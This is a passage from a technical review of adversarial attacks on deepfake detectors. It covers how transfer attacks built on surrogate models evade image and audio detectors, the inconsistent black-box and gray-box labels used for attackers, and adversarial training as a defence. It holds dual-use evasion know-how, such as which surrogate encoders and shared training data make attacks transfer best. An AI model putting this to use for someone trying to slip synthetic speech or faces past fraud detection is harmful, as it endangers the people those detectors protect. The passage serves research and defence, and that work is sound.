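The most controlled evidence concerns images, not audio. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors of fake faces, one for each combination of six network architectures (backbones), two kinds of pretraining and five sets of fakes. The detectors were pretrained either on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, or on face recognition. Four of the sets each contained one type of fake: face swaps, re-enactments (one person's expressions transferred to another's face), fully synthetic faces or edited faces. The fifth combined all four types. Each detector served as a surrogate for the other 59, which gives 3,540 pairs of surrogate and target.

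For each detector, the researchers altered 2,000 fake images with two attacks that had the same $L_\infty$ budget. AutoAttack combines standard attacks, here FAB, a random search and a form of PGD. CW–EOT pushes the surrogate's score past its threshold by a set margin while averaging over small random rotations, shifts, size changes and added noise. On average, both attacks fooled the surrogates they were designed against more than 99% of the time.

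A surrogate and target that share training data may also share a backbone, so a simple average would mix the two effects. Mamede and colleagues avoided this by fixing one design (a backbone and a kind of pretraining) for the surrogate and another for the target, then varying only the training data. For each pair of designs, the four single-type training sets give 16 combinations. The surrogate and target share training data in four of these and differ in the other twelve. The difference between the two groups' average success rates is the effect of sharing data for that pair of designs, and the researchers averaged it over 132 pairs.

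The table gives the increase in attack success rate, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW–EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 3.19 (1.68 to 4.70) | 19.03 (14.60 to 23.46) |
| Pretraining | 9.39 (7.58 to 11.20) | 21.25 (16.42 to 26.09) |
| Exact backbone | 22.34 (18.88 to 25.80) | 13.48 (9.71 to 17.25) |
| Type of network only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 (1.70 to 5.77) | 7.12 (4.35 to 9.88) |

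Shared training data made little difference under AutoAttack but helped the attacker more than a shared backbone did under CW–EOT. Leaving out any one backbone or training set did not change which effects were largest. Mamede and colleagues suggest that networks with the same backbone respond similarly to small changes, that shared data leads different networks to rely on some of the same fragile cues, and that each attack exploits one of these similarities more than the other. This is an interpretation, because they did not measure gradients or internal representations. The attacks also differ in both the margin and the averaging, and the study did not separate their effects.

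The 19.03 points are not a good measure of how much knowing a dataset helps. All 60 detectors trained on the same real images, so "different data" means only a different type of fake. No two detectors trained on different fake images of the same type, so the study can't separate the benefit of knowing a dataset's name from the benefit of having its files.

Some surrogates may also have missed the fake before the attack. A detector trained on face swaps might already score an edited face as real. The CW–EOT loss is zero once the score is past the margin, so the attack would barely change the image, and a target trained on edited faces would still catch it. The detectors did do worse on unfamiliar fakes. On average, a detector scored a random fake higher than a random real image 93.1% of the time when the fake was of the type it had trained on, but only 75.3% of the time for the full mixture.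 Counting only the fakes that both the surrogate and the target caught before the attack would remove this problem.

Mamede and colleagues also did not test the best-informed attacker, who follows a developer's published recipe on public data and so trains a model with the same backbone, pretraining and training data as the developer's detector. They trained each combination only once, so no two of their models share all three.

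Transfer was often high when the detectors' training data partly overlapped. CW–EOT attacks succeeded 24% to 34% of the time when one detector had trained on all four types of fake and the other on only swaps, re-enactments or synthetic faces. The rate was 13% to 14% when the other had trained on only edited faces. These comparisons do not control for backbone or pretraining.

### Averages and oracles

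The same altered images can make the detectors look fairly robust or almost defenceless. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the 60 targets.

| Measure | AutoAttack | CW–EOT | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the 59 other detectors as surrogates | 7.21% | 19.52% | – |
| Best candidate for each image, close matches excluded | 29.71% | 62.59% | 64.48% |
| Best candidate for each image, any other detector | 91.90% | 90.01% | 96.37% |

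Mamede and colleagues call the last two measures oracles. For each fake image, an oracle takes every altered version that the permitted surrogates produced and keeps the one that the target scores as most real. If $m(x_i)$ is the target's margin on version $i$, the oracle succeeds when

$$\min_i\, m(x_i) < 0 ,$$

which means that at least one version passes.

The stricter oracle excludes surrogates that have the target's backbone or whose training data contains all the target's fakes. The remaining surrogates are still trained on the same real images as the target and may share its pretraining, so 64.48% is not the success rate of an attacker whose surrogates have nothing in common with the target.

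Much of the gap between the averages and the oracles comes from the number of attempts. With both attacks and all 59 surrogates, the oracle has 118 versions of each image to choose from. If each of 59 surrogates had an independent 7.21% chance of producing a version that passes, at least one would succeed on 98.8% of images. The measured figure for AutoAttack is 91.90%, which is lower because the successes tend to fall on the same images.

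A transfer attacker never receives the target's scores, so they can't choose as the oracle does. The oracle figures are therefore upper limits on what this attacker could achieve by choosing among these versions. An attacker who could submit all 118 versions would reach the oracle's success rate, but that would be a query attack.

Without queries, the attacker has to choose one version in advance, and knowing about the target helps them choose well. When the surrogate and target had the same kind of pretraining, CW–EOT attacks succeeded 27% of the time for ImageNet and 33% for face recognition, compared with 6% and 12% when the pretraining differed. These rates are more realistic for a transfer attacker than 96.37%. A surrogate that also shared the target's training data would probably do better.

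### Singing-voice detectors with public encoders

Liao and colleagues designed MARS, their attack on detectors of synthetic singing, around the public speech encoders that many such detectors use.

MARS compares a public encoder with a copy that the attacker has fine-tuned to detect fake singing. Each encoder turns a recording into a vector of length 1. Let $z_0$ be the public encoder's vector for the original fake and $z_1$ the fine-tuned copy's. The final layer of the public encoders was useless for telling real singing from fake, with EERs between 50.7% and 56.4%, so any sensitivity to fakes in $z_1$ should come largely from the fine-tuning. MARS looks for a perturbation that lowers

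$$L(\delta) = -\,z_{\text{public}}(x+\delta)\cdot z_0 \;+\; \gamma\; z_{\text{tuned}}(x+\delta)\cdot z_1 ,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term keeps the song close to the original in the public encoder's representation, which should preserve its content. The second moves the fine-tuned encoder's output away from its response to the fake. In each round, MARS also takes a trial step away from $z_0$ and computes the gradient there. The researchers argue that this keeps the perturbation from following directions that matter only to the surrogate.

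Liao and colleagues trained their surrogates on the validation split of CtrSVDD and the 24 targets on its training split, so the attacker had the right dataset but not the same files. MARS still succeeded 89% of the time on average, compared with 49% for PGD. They trained no surrogate on the targets' own files, so we don't know how much using different files lowered the success rate, but using the same files could have raised MARS's average by at most 11 percentage points.

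The two surrogates use wav2vec 2.0 Base and WavLM Large, and six of the targets use one of these encoders. The published results give the following averages.

| Attack | Six targets with a surrogate's encoder | Eighteen targets with other encoders |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 52% | 48% |
| MARS | 91% | 89% |

Sharing the exact encoder seems to have added only two to four percentage points, far less than shared pretraining added for images under CW–EOT. But this estimate doesn't isolate the effect of sharing, because some encoders may produce detectors that are harder to fool from any surrogate. The encoders may also be too similar for sharing the exact one to matter much. WavLM and HuBERT, for example, both learn by predicting masked stretches of speech.

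PGD had its lowest success rate, 15%, against XLS-R. One possible reason is a mismatch in pretraining data, since XLS-R learned from speech in many languages and WavLM learned mainly from English. XLS-R also produced the most accurate detector in the paper's only comparison of the eight encoders, which could equally explain its resistance. That resistance did not extend to MARS, a better attack, which fooled the XLS-R detectors 86% of the time or slightly more.

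The choice of surrogates mattered too. When both surrogates used encoders from the WavLM family, MARS succeeded only 57% of the time against an XLS-R target. In the main tests, the combination of wav2vec 2.0 Base and WavLM Large succeeded between 81% and 93% of the time against such targets. Adding a third encoder made almost no difference. Liao and colleagues recommend combining encoders with different pretraining objectives, such as WavLM, which predicts masked speech, and wav2vec 2.0, which learns to pick the right sound from a set of decoys. This fits the argument for attacking several surrogates at once, since the peculiarities of two differently trained encoders are more likely to cancel out. However, differently trained encoders don't always work well together. WavLM Base and XLS-R did poorly as a pair, which the researchers attribute to conflicting gradients.

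It is less clear why MARS does so much better than PGD. Removing the trial step lowered its average success rate only from 86.73% to 85.69%. Yet a baseline called Joint Optimization, which also appears to be MARS without the trial step, averaged only about 61% on what seem to be the same targets. The paper does not explain why these two results differ.

Liao and colleagues also attacked songs from two other datasets, with high success rates. These tests change the songs but apparently not the detectors' training data, so they provide little evidence about an attacker who trains on the wrong dataset.

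### Choosing speech that a detector misses

An attacker can also use knowledge of the training data without computing a perturbation. The tool FoeGlass (Dehdashtian, Seidman and colleagues, 2026) searches for synthetic speech that a detector already misses. A language model writes a short text, a text-to-speech system reads it aloud, and a detector scores the result. The language model then receives the score, along with a warning if the clip is too similar to earlier ones, and writes another text.

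FoeGlass is a query attack on the detector that provides the scores. It becomes a transfer attack if the attacker runs that detector privately and submits the chosen clips to a different one.

Dehdashtian and colleagues tested four detector designs. Each had two public versions, one trained on ASVspoof 5 and the other on VoxCelebSpoof, another dataset of real and fake speech. The ASVspoof 5 training data includes speech from VITS, one of the text-to-speech systems in the experiment. The table shows the share of new VITS clips that each detector missed. "Ordinary" clips come from texts written without feedback, and the FoeGlass search started without any successful examples.

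| Detector design | ASVspoof 5: ordinary | ASVspoof 5: FoeGlass | VoxCelebSpoof: ordinary | VoxCelebSpoof: FoeGlass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, constant-Q spectrogram | 16.9% | 74.2% | 42.0% | 94.0% |
| Vision transformer, mel spectrogram | 9.0% | 10.7% | 48.8% | 96.2% |
| Vision transformer, MFCC | 64.2% | 90.8% | 32.6% | 95.3% |
| Audio spectrogram transformer | 2.2% | 8.4% | 51.2% | 76.2% |

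Training on VITS speech seems to have usually helped, but not reliably. All four versions trained on ASVspoof 5 missed fewer than 0.4% of the VITS clips in that dataset, yet the constant-Q version missed 16.9% of ordinary new VITS clips and 74.2% of those found by FoeGlass. A dataset evidently covers only part of what a generator can produce. An attacker who knows which generators are in the training data can look for unusual output from one of them or use a generator that is missing from the data.

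Results with Kokoro-82M, a newer text-to-speech system, show how much the choice of generator can matter. The three vision transformers trained on ASVspoof 5 missed between 59% and 100% of ordinary Kokoro clips, so an attacker would hardly have needed FoeGlass or any other attack against them. The same three designs missed none when trained on VoxCelebSpoof. The audio spectrogram transformer missed more than 95% whichever dataset it was trained on.

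In almost all cases, clips chosen using one detector also fooled the others more often than ordinary clips did. Dehdashtian and colleagues do not give separate averages for pairs of detectors with the same and with different training data, so their results do not show how much sharing a dataset adds to this transfer.

### The missing audio experiment

No published audio study appears to vary only the surrogate's training data. *D-CAPTCHA++* (2024), a study of a CAPTCHA meant to expose deepfake callers, offers partial evidence. Its surrogate, an LCNN, was trained on recordings the attacker had collected, while the targets (RawNet2, SpecRNet and RawNet3) were trained on ASVspoof 2019 and 2021. But the architectures also differed, and the attacker used the targets to label the surrogate's recordings, which a transfer attacker can't do.

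Research on images has gone further. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) compares attacks in which the surrogate and target differ in model, dataset or both. According to Mamede and colleagues, the attacks remained effective in these cases, but the study does not isolate which shared properties make transfer stronger.

For audio, the simplest test would keep the target, the preprocessing and the surrogate's architecture fixed. The experimenter would train one surrogate on the target's own training files, another on different files from the same dataset, and a third on a different dataset. The difference in attack success between the first two would show how much it helps to have the files, and the difference between the second and third would show how much it helps to know which dataset the target was trained on. If the target used a pretrained encoder, the experimenter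 could repeat the test with a different encoder in the surrogates.

Each surrogate would need several training runs because, as *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me* (2026) notes, choices other than architecture and training data can profoundly change a model's behaviour. That paper examines whether the parts of a recording that are enough for one audio model are also enough for another.

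### Failed transfer in other speech systems

Shared training data does not guarantee transfer. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, attacked four networks that remove background noise from speech and had similar training data. They measured how much each network changed a standard intelligibility score between its input and its output. With full access to a network, the attacks made it lower the score by 0.49 to 1.25. When the researchers applied the perturbations made for one network to the other three, the score rose by 0.03 to 0.08, similar to the average rise of about 0.04 without an attack.

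Attacks also failed to transfer between three published versions of Demucs, one of these networks. Schwarzer and colleagues then allowed louder perturbations and computed them on two versions together. The third version's output got slightly worse but remained intelligible.

The strict limit on loudness may be part of the reason. Schwarzer and colleagues kept most of their perturbations well below the level the speech should mask, and they note that an earlier study found transfer between denoising networks when the perturbations were audible. Under the first-order formula, an attack with a very small perturbation budget transfers only if the cosine is close to 1.

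In speech recognition, perturbations that make one recogniser output a chosen sentence usually fail on another. *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, 2022) investigated why and identified six factors, including the type of input, the use of MFCC features, recurrent layers, and the sizes of the vocabulary and the output sequence. The 2025 denoising results suggest that weak transfer is not limited to speech recognition, although the task and the attacker's goal differ.

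A detector should be easier to attack than a speech recogniser or a denoising network because it has only two possible answers. To make a recogniser output a particular ten-word sentence, an attacker has to get all ten words right. If each word transferred independently 80% of the time, the whole sentence would transfer only 11% of the time. To attack a denoising network, the attacker has to spoil an output of many thousands of numbers. A detector only requires moving one score past a threshold, and the only wrong answer it can give on a fake is "real", which is the answer the attacker wants.

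Attacks on two-class detectors can still fail almost completely when the attacker knows the training data. In 2022 experiments by Deng and colleagues, almost no perturbation made on a surrogate model fooled the RawNets, although the surrogates had the same training set.

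## Why the same attack is called black-box, gray-box or neither

Papers use different names for an attacker who can't query the detector but knows the usual preprocessing and the public training datasets. Some call this attacker black-box, others use a separate word such as "agnostic", and some definitions make the attacker gray-box. Much of the disagreement comes from two conventions, one based on what a tester knows about a system's internals and the other on whether an attacker can compute the target's gradients.

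### Knowledge of the internals or access to the gradients

Special Publication 800-53A, a guide to assessing security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines black-box, gray-box and white-box testing as testing with no, some and substantial knowledge of a system's internal structure, respectively. Under these definitions, the transfer attacker is gray-box because they know which recordings the model was trained on and roughly how the developer prepared them, but not the weights.

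The international software-testing standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, supports this only in part, because it classifies tests by how they are derived, not by what the tester knows. Black-box tests are derived from a program's specification, meaning its external inputs and outputs, and white-box tests from its internal structure. Someone who wrote the program can still run a black-box test on it. By the same reasoning, SimBA is a black-box attack even if the attacker knows that the target was trained on ASVspoof 2019, because it uses only the target's scores. A transfer attack is harder to classify because the attacker uses the internal structure of the surrogate model, not that of the target.

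Much machine-learning research calls an attack white-box if the attacker has the target's gradients and black-box otherwise. *Adversarial Example Games* (2020), which studies images, describes white-box attackers as having the model's parameters and outputs, and black-box attackers as having restricted access, such as a limited number of queries. Its own attacker can't query the target, but has a dataset similar to the target's training data and knows the target's model class. The paper notes that earlier work often calls related settings "blackbox transfer attacks". Its attacker is close to the transfer attacker, who has to guess the architecture. Under the gradient convention, knowing the training data doesn't change what an attack is called.

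Some machine-learning researchers still classify attacks by what the attacker knows. *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 survey by Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, divides that knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters.

- An attacker with perfect knowledge (white-box) has all four.
- An attacker with limited knowledge (gray-box) typically knows the features but not the parameters, and trains a surrogate on similar data. If the learning algorithm is also unknown, the surrogate uses a substitute.
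- An attacker with zero knowledge (black-box) has none of the four and relies on the target's answers to queries. Biggio and Roli caution that even this attacker knows what task the system performs and has some idea of the features it uses.

The transfer attacker belongs in the middle group, and knows more about the training data than that group usually does.

### NIST's taxonomy

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's voluntary guidance on the subject, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out to create a standard terminology. They classify attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data, architecture and hyperparameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and may be able to query the model but has no other information about its training. A gray-box attacker falls in between and might, for example, know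 the feature representation and have data "distributed identically to the training data".

This example closely resembles the transfer attacker. Someone who downloads the datasets the developer used has data from the same distribution, provided that the developer used nothing else. The attacker may have only part of the second item, because they can know that a detector resamples to 16 kHz and removes silences without knowing whether it then computes LFCC or takes the raw waveform. Even so, the attacker knows too much about the training to be black-box under these definitions and too little to be white-box.

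However, Vassilev and colleagues list transferability among the methods for black-box settings in their overview of evasion attacks, next to methods that estimate gradients from queries. Their detailed section on black-box evasion names two main classes, score-based and decision-based, which both need queries. Transferability has its own section, which covers surrogates trained with or without the target's outputs. The taxonomy has an identifier for black-box evasion but not for transfer.

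These passages can be reconciled because the definitions of knowledge classify attackers and the overview classifies methods. A transfer attack requires nothing from inside the target, but the attacker may still know a lot about it. The NIST taxonomy does not make this distinction, so two evaluators could both cite it and give the same attack different names.

The term "white-box" has a similar problem. The general definition includes knowledge of the training data, and an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data is one of the gray-box examples. The section on white-box evasion mentions only the architecture and parameters. Someone who downloads a detector whose developer published the weights but not the training data is therefore a gray-box attacker under the first definition and a white-box attacker under the second. The second is more useful for evasion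 attacks, because computing the gradient requires the weights but not the training data.

The label affects how realistic an attack sounds. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because the attacker needs no knowledge of the system and uses interfaces open to ordinary users. Neither reason applies to a transfer attacker, who needs some knowledge of the target but doesn't need access to test inputs on it. Citing this passage therefore doesn't support the claim that a transfer attack is practical, even if the attack is labeled black-box.

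### MITRE's two black-box techniques

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. It has separate entries for query attacks and surrogate attacks. In *Black-Box Optimization*, the attacker has access to the target's inference API, the interface that returns its outputs, and MITRE warns that the victim may be monitoring it. In *Black-Box Transfer*, the attacker has full access to one or more surrogate models, computes the perturbation on those, and relies on it to generalise to the target.

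The separation is incomplete, because a Black-Box Transfer attacker with API access may use it to check the attack and improve the proxies. The entry therefore covers both an attacker who never queries the target and the hybrid attacker of Papernot and colleagues, who queries it to label training data. An evaluator who cites the technique still has to state whether the attacker made any queries.

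"Black-box" also means something different in each entry. In the optimization entry, it means API access. In the transfer entry, API access is optional, so the term can only mean that the attacker can't see the target's internals. Neither entry specifies what the attacker knows about the training data or the preprocessing. The proxies only have to be "representative of the target model", which could be true of a proxy trained on the target's own files or of one that resembles the target by chance.

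### Labels in papers on deepfake detectors

Research on audio detectors uses all of these conventions. Kawa and colleagues call their scenario "transferability" rather than black-box, though they write that it "can be compared to the black-box setting" because the attacker has limited information.

Liu and colleagues reserve "black-box" for attackers who can query the detector, and call those who can't "agnostic". They describe white-box, black-box and agnostic attackers as having full, partial and no knowledge, respectively. NIST calls partial knowledge gray-box, but in Liu and colleagues' definition that knowledge consists of the detector's outputs.

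Farooq and colleagues define a gray-box attacker as one who knows the detector's architecture but not its parameters, and a black-box attacker as one who has no internal knowledge and can only query the detector. Their experiments follow neither definition closely. In the gray-box test, the attacker knew the family of designs but not the exact one. In the black-box test, they transferred the attack to other detectors and reported no queries, although they list transferable attacks separately from white-box, gray-box and black-box attacks.

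They also write that Kawa and colleagues tested white-box and transferability attacks but ignored gray-box and black-box scenarios. If "black-box" means an attack through queries, this is correct, but their own experiments didn't include one either. If it means the kind of attack they themselves tested, Kawa and colleagues had already tested it in 2022, with three detectors. Much of the apparent gap in the literature comes from calling the same attack by a different name.

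*Audio-deepfake detection* (Rabhi, Bakiras and Di Pietro, 2024) uses "graybox" for a much stronger attacker. The target, Deep4SNet, turns each recording into a histogram image and classifies it with a convolutional network. The attacker knows Deep4SNet's architecture, weights and training data, but not whether it has an added defence or how that defence works. Rabhi and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks are often classed as white-box. Under their definition, FGSM computed on the target's own weights can count as a graybox attack. They define a black-box attacker as one who doesn't know the architecture or parameters, so they would class the transfer attacker as black-box.

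Their choice of "graybox" makes sense when a defender adds a secret filter to a public model, because the term separates an attacker who does not know about the filter from one who has studied it. In their main attack, however, Deep4SNet had no added defence, so the attacker knew everything about the system and the attack was effectively white-box.

Recent papers on images use longer labels. *ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026) attacks deepfake image detectors in a "strict no-query black-box transfer" setting. The attacker has full access to three surrogates but doesn't know the target's architecture, parameters or gradients. The target scores each image only once, after the attacker has finished, so the score can't influence the attack. Korgialas and colleagues added "strict" because an earlier version of the method, which they also describe as a transfer attack, used the target's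 probability output to choose between candidate images. The longer label rules this out, but their definition still doesn't mention the training data.

The term "transfer-based" also doesn't specify what data the attacker has. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) notes that many transfer-based attacks assume good auxiliary data, such as data from the target's own training set. The paper studies query attackers who lack such data. In one experiment, the attackers use pictures of faces to attack models that identify bird species.

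### Attackers with almost no data

In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) use "no-box" for an attacker who not only can't query the target but also has no information about the model and no access to its training set. This attacker has only a small number of examples from the same field, at most 20 images in most of the experiments. Li and colleagues count access to the architecture, the parameters or the training set as internal access, so under their scheme a transfer attacker who holds the target's training data is neither no-box nor black-box.

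The no-box definition limits how many examples the attacker can have. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses this definition, despite the words "black-box" in its title. It explains that an attacker with as many samples as the target's developer could train a similar surrogate, so forbidding access to the training data would be pointless. A transfer attacker with the ASVspoof 2019 training set has more than 25,000 labelled clips.

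An attacker who knows less can still mount a strong attack. Li and colleagues trained a small network on ten face images for each picture they attacked. The resulting perturbations reduced the accuracy of a commercial celebrity-recognition system from 100% to 15.40%, about as much as perturbations computed on a well-known pretrained face recogniser did. However, their face tests allowed large perturbations, with each pixel changing by up to a tenth of the full brightness range.

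The table shows where the transfer attacker belongs under each scheme.

| Scheme | Name for the transfer attacker | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Security testing | gray-box | knows part of how the system works |
| Gradient convention | black-box | lacks the target's gradients |
| Biggio and Roli | limited knowledge, gray-box | knows the data and some of the features, but not the parameters |
| NIST, definitions of attacker knowledge | gray-box | knows more than a black-box attacker may |
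| NIST, overview of evasion attacks | black-box | uses transferability |
| MITRE ATLAS | Black-Box Transfer | computes the attack on a proxy model |
| Kawa and colleagues | transferability, compared to black-box | attacks a different model |
| Liu and colleagues | agnostic | can't query |
| Farooq and colleagues, definitions | transferable; none of the three boxes fits | black-box requires queries, gray-box the architecture |
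| Farooq and colleagues, experiments | black-box | attacks a detector of another design |
| Rabhi and colleagues | black-box | doesn't know the architecture or parameters |
| Korgialas and colleagues | strict no-query black-box transfer | never uses the target's answers |
| Li and colleagues | neither black-box nor no-box | has the training data |

### Success rates that share a label

Farooq and colleagues report that gray-box attacks reduced a detector's accuracy from 92% to 54%. Rabhi and colleagues report that a gray-box attack reduced Deep4SNet's accuracy from 98.5% to 0.08%. From these figures, it seems that either Deep4SNet is far more fragile than the first detector or the second attack is far more effective.

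Neither conclusion follows, because the attacker who reduced accuracy to 0.08% had the target's weights and the other attacker did not. Farooq and colleagues' white-box attack, which reduced accuracy from 98% to 26%, is a closer comparison, but still a poor one because the two attacks produced different things. Farooq and colleagues altered fake recordings and tried to preserve the words, while the 0.08% attack started from random noise and generated histograms with no fake speech behind them.

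Two attacks with the same label can also have very different success rates against a single detector. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments on TruMix, a query attack with 5,000 queries got 99.80% of recordings labelled as real, and a transfer attack got 12.58%. Both are black-box under the gradient convention. If two developers sold this same detector and each published one of these figures as its "black-box attack success rate", a buyer would think one product was about eight times as easy to fool as the other.

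### Describing the attacker along several dimensions

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, propose describing the attacker's resources separately. They surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them along four dimensions:

- whether the attacker can query the target interactively before submitting the final input
- what the target returns, which may be a label, the scores of the top few classes, or all the scores
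- how far the attacker's data overlaps with the distribution of the target's training data (not at all, partly or completely)
- whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

They add a category for surrogates that someone else has already trained, classified by their training data. An audio deepfake detector has only two classes, so the score for one usually gives the score for the other. The second dimension then reduces to a label or a score.

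The transfer attacker cannot query the target but has enough data, all of it overlapping with the target's training data. If the target was also trained on a company's private recordings, the overlap is only partial. In 2023, Suya and colleagues identified a gap that a label such as "black-box" would not have revealed. They found no attack, with or without queries, designed for someone with plenty of data that overlaps only partly or not at all with the target's, although they considered this perhaps the most realistic case.

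Suya and colleagues also show that comparing attackers with unequal resources can be misleading. An earlier paper had introduced ODS-RGF, a query attack that uses surrogates to choose its perturbations, and compared it with Square Attack, a random search that uses none. ODS-RGF needed 1,242 queries on average and Square Attack 2,317. Suya and colleagues then gave Square Attack the same four surrogates. They tried ordinary transfer attacks first and ran the random search only on the images on which these failed. The average fell to 117 queries, with a success rate of 100%, compared with 97.7% for ODS-RGF. Both original attacks were black-box and received the target's full scores, but the apparent advantage of ODS-RGF came from its surrogates.

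More information doesn't guarantee a better attack either. In another of their experiments, an attack that used only the target's label mostly outperformed one that also used the top class's score. The scale from black-box to white-box describes what information an attacker has, but a published success rate also depends on how well the attack uses that information.

Suya and colleagues' scheme has no dimension for preprocessing. Suppose two transfer attackers both have the target's training data, and the target takes raw audio. One knows this and trains a raw-audio surrogate, while the other assumes LFCC input. The scheme would put both attackers in the same category, because it defines overlap by the recordings and not by how the detector processes them. Yet their success rates could differ greatly. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, perturbations from an LFCC surrogate nearly always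 fooled other spectral detectors but never fooled the raw-waveform one.

The scheme also lacks two other distinctions. "Complete overlap" covers both the target's exact training files and a fresh sample from the same distribution, so it doesn't distinguish an attacker who has the files from one who knows only the dataset's name. The scheme also has no dimension for architecture, although Suya and colleagues mention that identifying the target's design can make an attack more successful. These omissions are understandable in a survey of image classifiers, many of which take inputs of a standard size. For audio, the description needs to include at least the type of input the model receives, the preprocessing operations, their exact parameters, and any pretrained encoder the surrogate shares with the target.

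Some existing frameworks cover part of this. NIST's taxonomy cites one by Suciu and colleagues that classifies gray-box attacks by what the attacker knows about the features, the algorithm and the training examples, each considered separately. Preprocessing would fit under features, though an evaluator would still have to distinguish the operations from their parameters.

A full description of the attacker also leaves out how much effort went into the attack. When Suya and colleagues let one transfer attack run longer, its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, even though the attacker knew nothing more. The attacks fooled their surrogates almost immediately, so an evaluator who stopped at that point would have recorded a much lower success rate on the target.

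### The case for short labels

Suya and colleagues' scheme has 24 cells even without preprocessing, and few readers will remember them. A short label fits in a title, a table heading or a risk register, and gives a non-specialist a rough idea of how much the attacker needed. "White-box" does this fairly well because, apart from disputes about training data and hidden defences, nearly everyone uses it for an attacker who has the weights.

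Familiar labels also help researchers find each other's work. Suya and colleagues searched for papers with the words "transfer", "attack", "black-box" and "query", so they could easily have missed a paper that used only "agnostic". They keep "black-box" in their title and use "transfer attacks" as another name for attacks without interactive access.

Adding one word to a label can remove most of the ambiguity. "Black-box" alone covers two kinds of attacker, which "black-box transfer" and "black-box query" distinguish. MITRE's catalogue already has an entry for black-box transfer. "Gray-box" is harder to clarify because NIST's definition includes both an attacker who has the weights and one who has only similar data and knowledge of the features, and no second word in common use distinguishes them.

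The labels do the most harm in abstracts, where they appear beside a number without a definition. Farooq and colleagues' abstract lists three drops in accuracy as white-box, gray-box and black-box but does not define the terms. A short description of the attacker's access, such as "no queries, surrogates trained on ASVspoof 2019", would have fitted in the same sentence.

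## Defences, and whether secrecy helps

A developer can train a detector to resist perturbations, process incoming audio to remove them, or keep the detector's design secret so that attackers build worse surrogates. How well each defence works depends on what the attacker knows, including whether the attacker knows about the defence.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the training recordings and trains the detector on the results with their correct labels. The standard version looks for network weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low under the worst perturbation within the budget:

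$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}J(D_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's optimisation problem, which PGD or a similar attack solves approximately. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the altered recordings.

This should also help against transfer attacks, because it discourages a detector from relying on the fragile cues that transferred perturbations often reverse. But those cues also help identify unaltered fakes, so a detector that stops using them may make more mistakes when nobody is attacking.

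Kawa and colleagues wanted a detector that would resist several attacks. Some attacks are easier to learn than others, for example because they leave background noise, so their adaptive method trains more often on the attacks the detector currently handles worst. The method keeps probabilities $w_0,\dots,w_N$, where $w_0$ is the chance of training on unaltered audio and each of the others is the chance of using one of the $N$ attacks.

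1. Draw an option $i$ from the list, alter the recordings accordingly and train on them.
2. Cap the resulting loss at 1.
3. Move the option's probability one-fifth of the way towards the capped loss: $w_i \leftarrow \tfrac15\min(\text{loss}_i,1)+\tfrac45 w_i$. This gradual update is called momentum.
4. Divide every probability by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Average each probability with a fixed value, which is $\tfrac13$ for unaltered audio and $\tfrac{2}{3N}$ for each attack.

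Suppose there are three attacks and the probabilities start at fixed values of 33% for unaltered audio and 22% for each attack. If a PGD batch produces a loss of 2, the method caps it at 1, and step 5 raises the probability of PGD to 27%. The probability of unaltered audio falls to 31% and that of each other attack to 21%. Because half of every probability in step 5 comes from a constant, the probability of unaltered audio can never fall below one-sixth, nor that of any of the three attacks below one-ninth.

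A simpler version of the method, without momentum and step 5, did worse than choosing attacks at random, because high losses early in training made one or a few attacks dominate. Adding capping and momentum made it slightly better than random, and adding step 5 made it clearly better. Step 5 both protects the share of unaltered audio and evens out the attacks, so these results do not show which effect mattered.

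### What the training did for LCNN

Kawa and colleagues applied the method only to LCNN, fine-tuning the existing network for ten epochs. The table shows EERs averaged over the nine attack settings, recalculated from the published results. For the white-box attacks after training, this average is 0.1242, although the paper's text gives 0.1247.

| Attack on LCNN | EER before training | EER after training | Rise over clean EER, before | Rise over clean EER, after |
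|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0227 | 0.0882 | – | – |
| White-box | 0.7870 | 0.1242 | 0.7643 | 0.0360 |
| Transfer from SpecRNet | 0.2001 | 0.1311 | 0.1774 | 0.0429 |
| Transfer from RawNet3 | 0.0566 | 0.0955 | 0.0339 | 0.0073 |

The paper reports a single transfer average, which fell from 0.1283 before training to 0.1133 after. This small improvement combines a large gain against SpecRNet, where eight of the nine settings improved, with a loss against RawNet3, where eight of the nine got worse.

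The reason for the difference is in the last two columns. Both kinds of transfer attack do much less damage to the hardened (adversarially trained) LCNN, but its clean EER is nearly four times that of the original. Attacks from RawNet3 were so weak to begin with that the original LCNN made fewer errors under them than the hardened one made with no attack.

Whether the trade is worth making therefore depends on how common attacks are. If we treat each EER as the error rate on that kind of recording, the hardened LCNN makes fewer errors overall only if white-box attacks affect more than about 9% of recordings, or transfer attacks from SpecRNet affect nearly half. This rough estimate ignores that each EER has its own threshold and that a bank might accept many false alarms to stop one expensive fraud.

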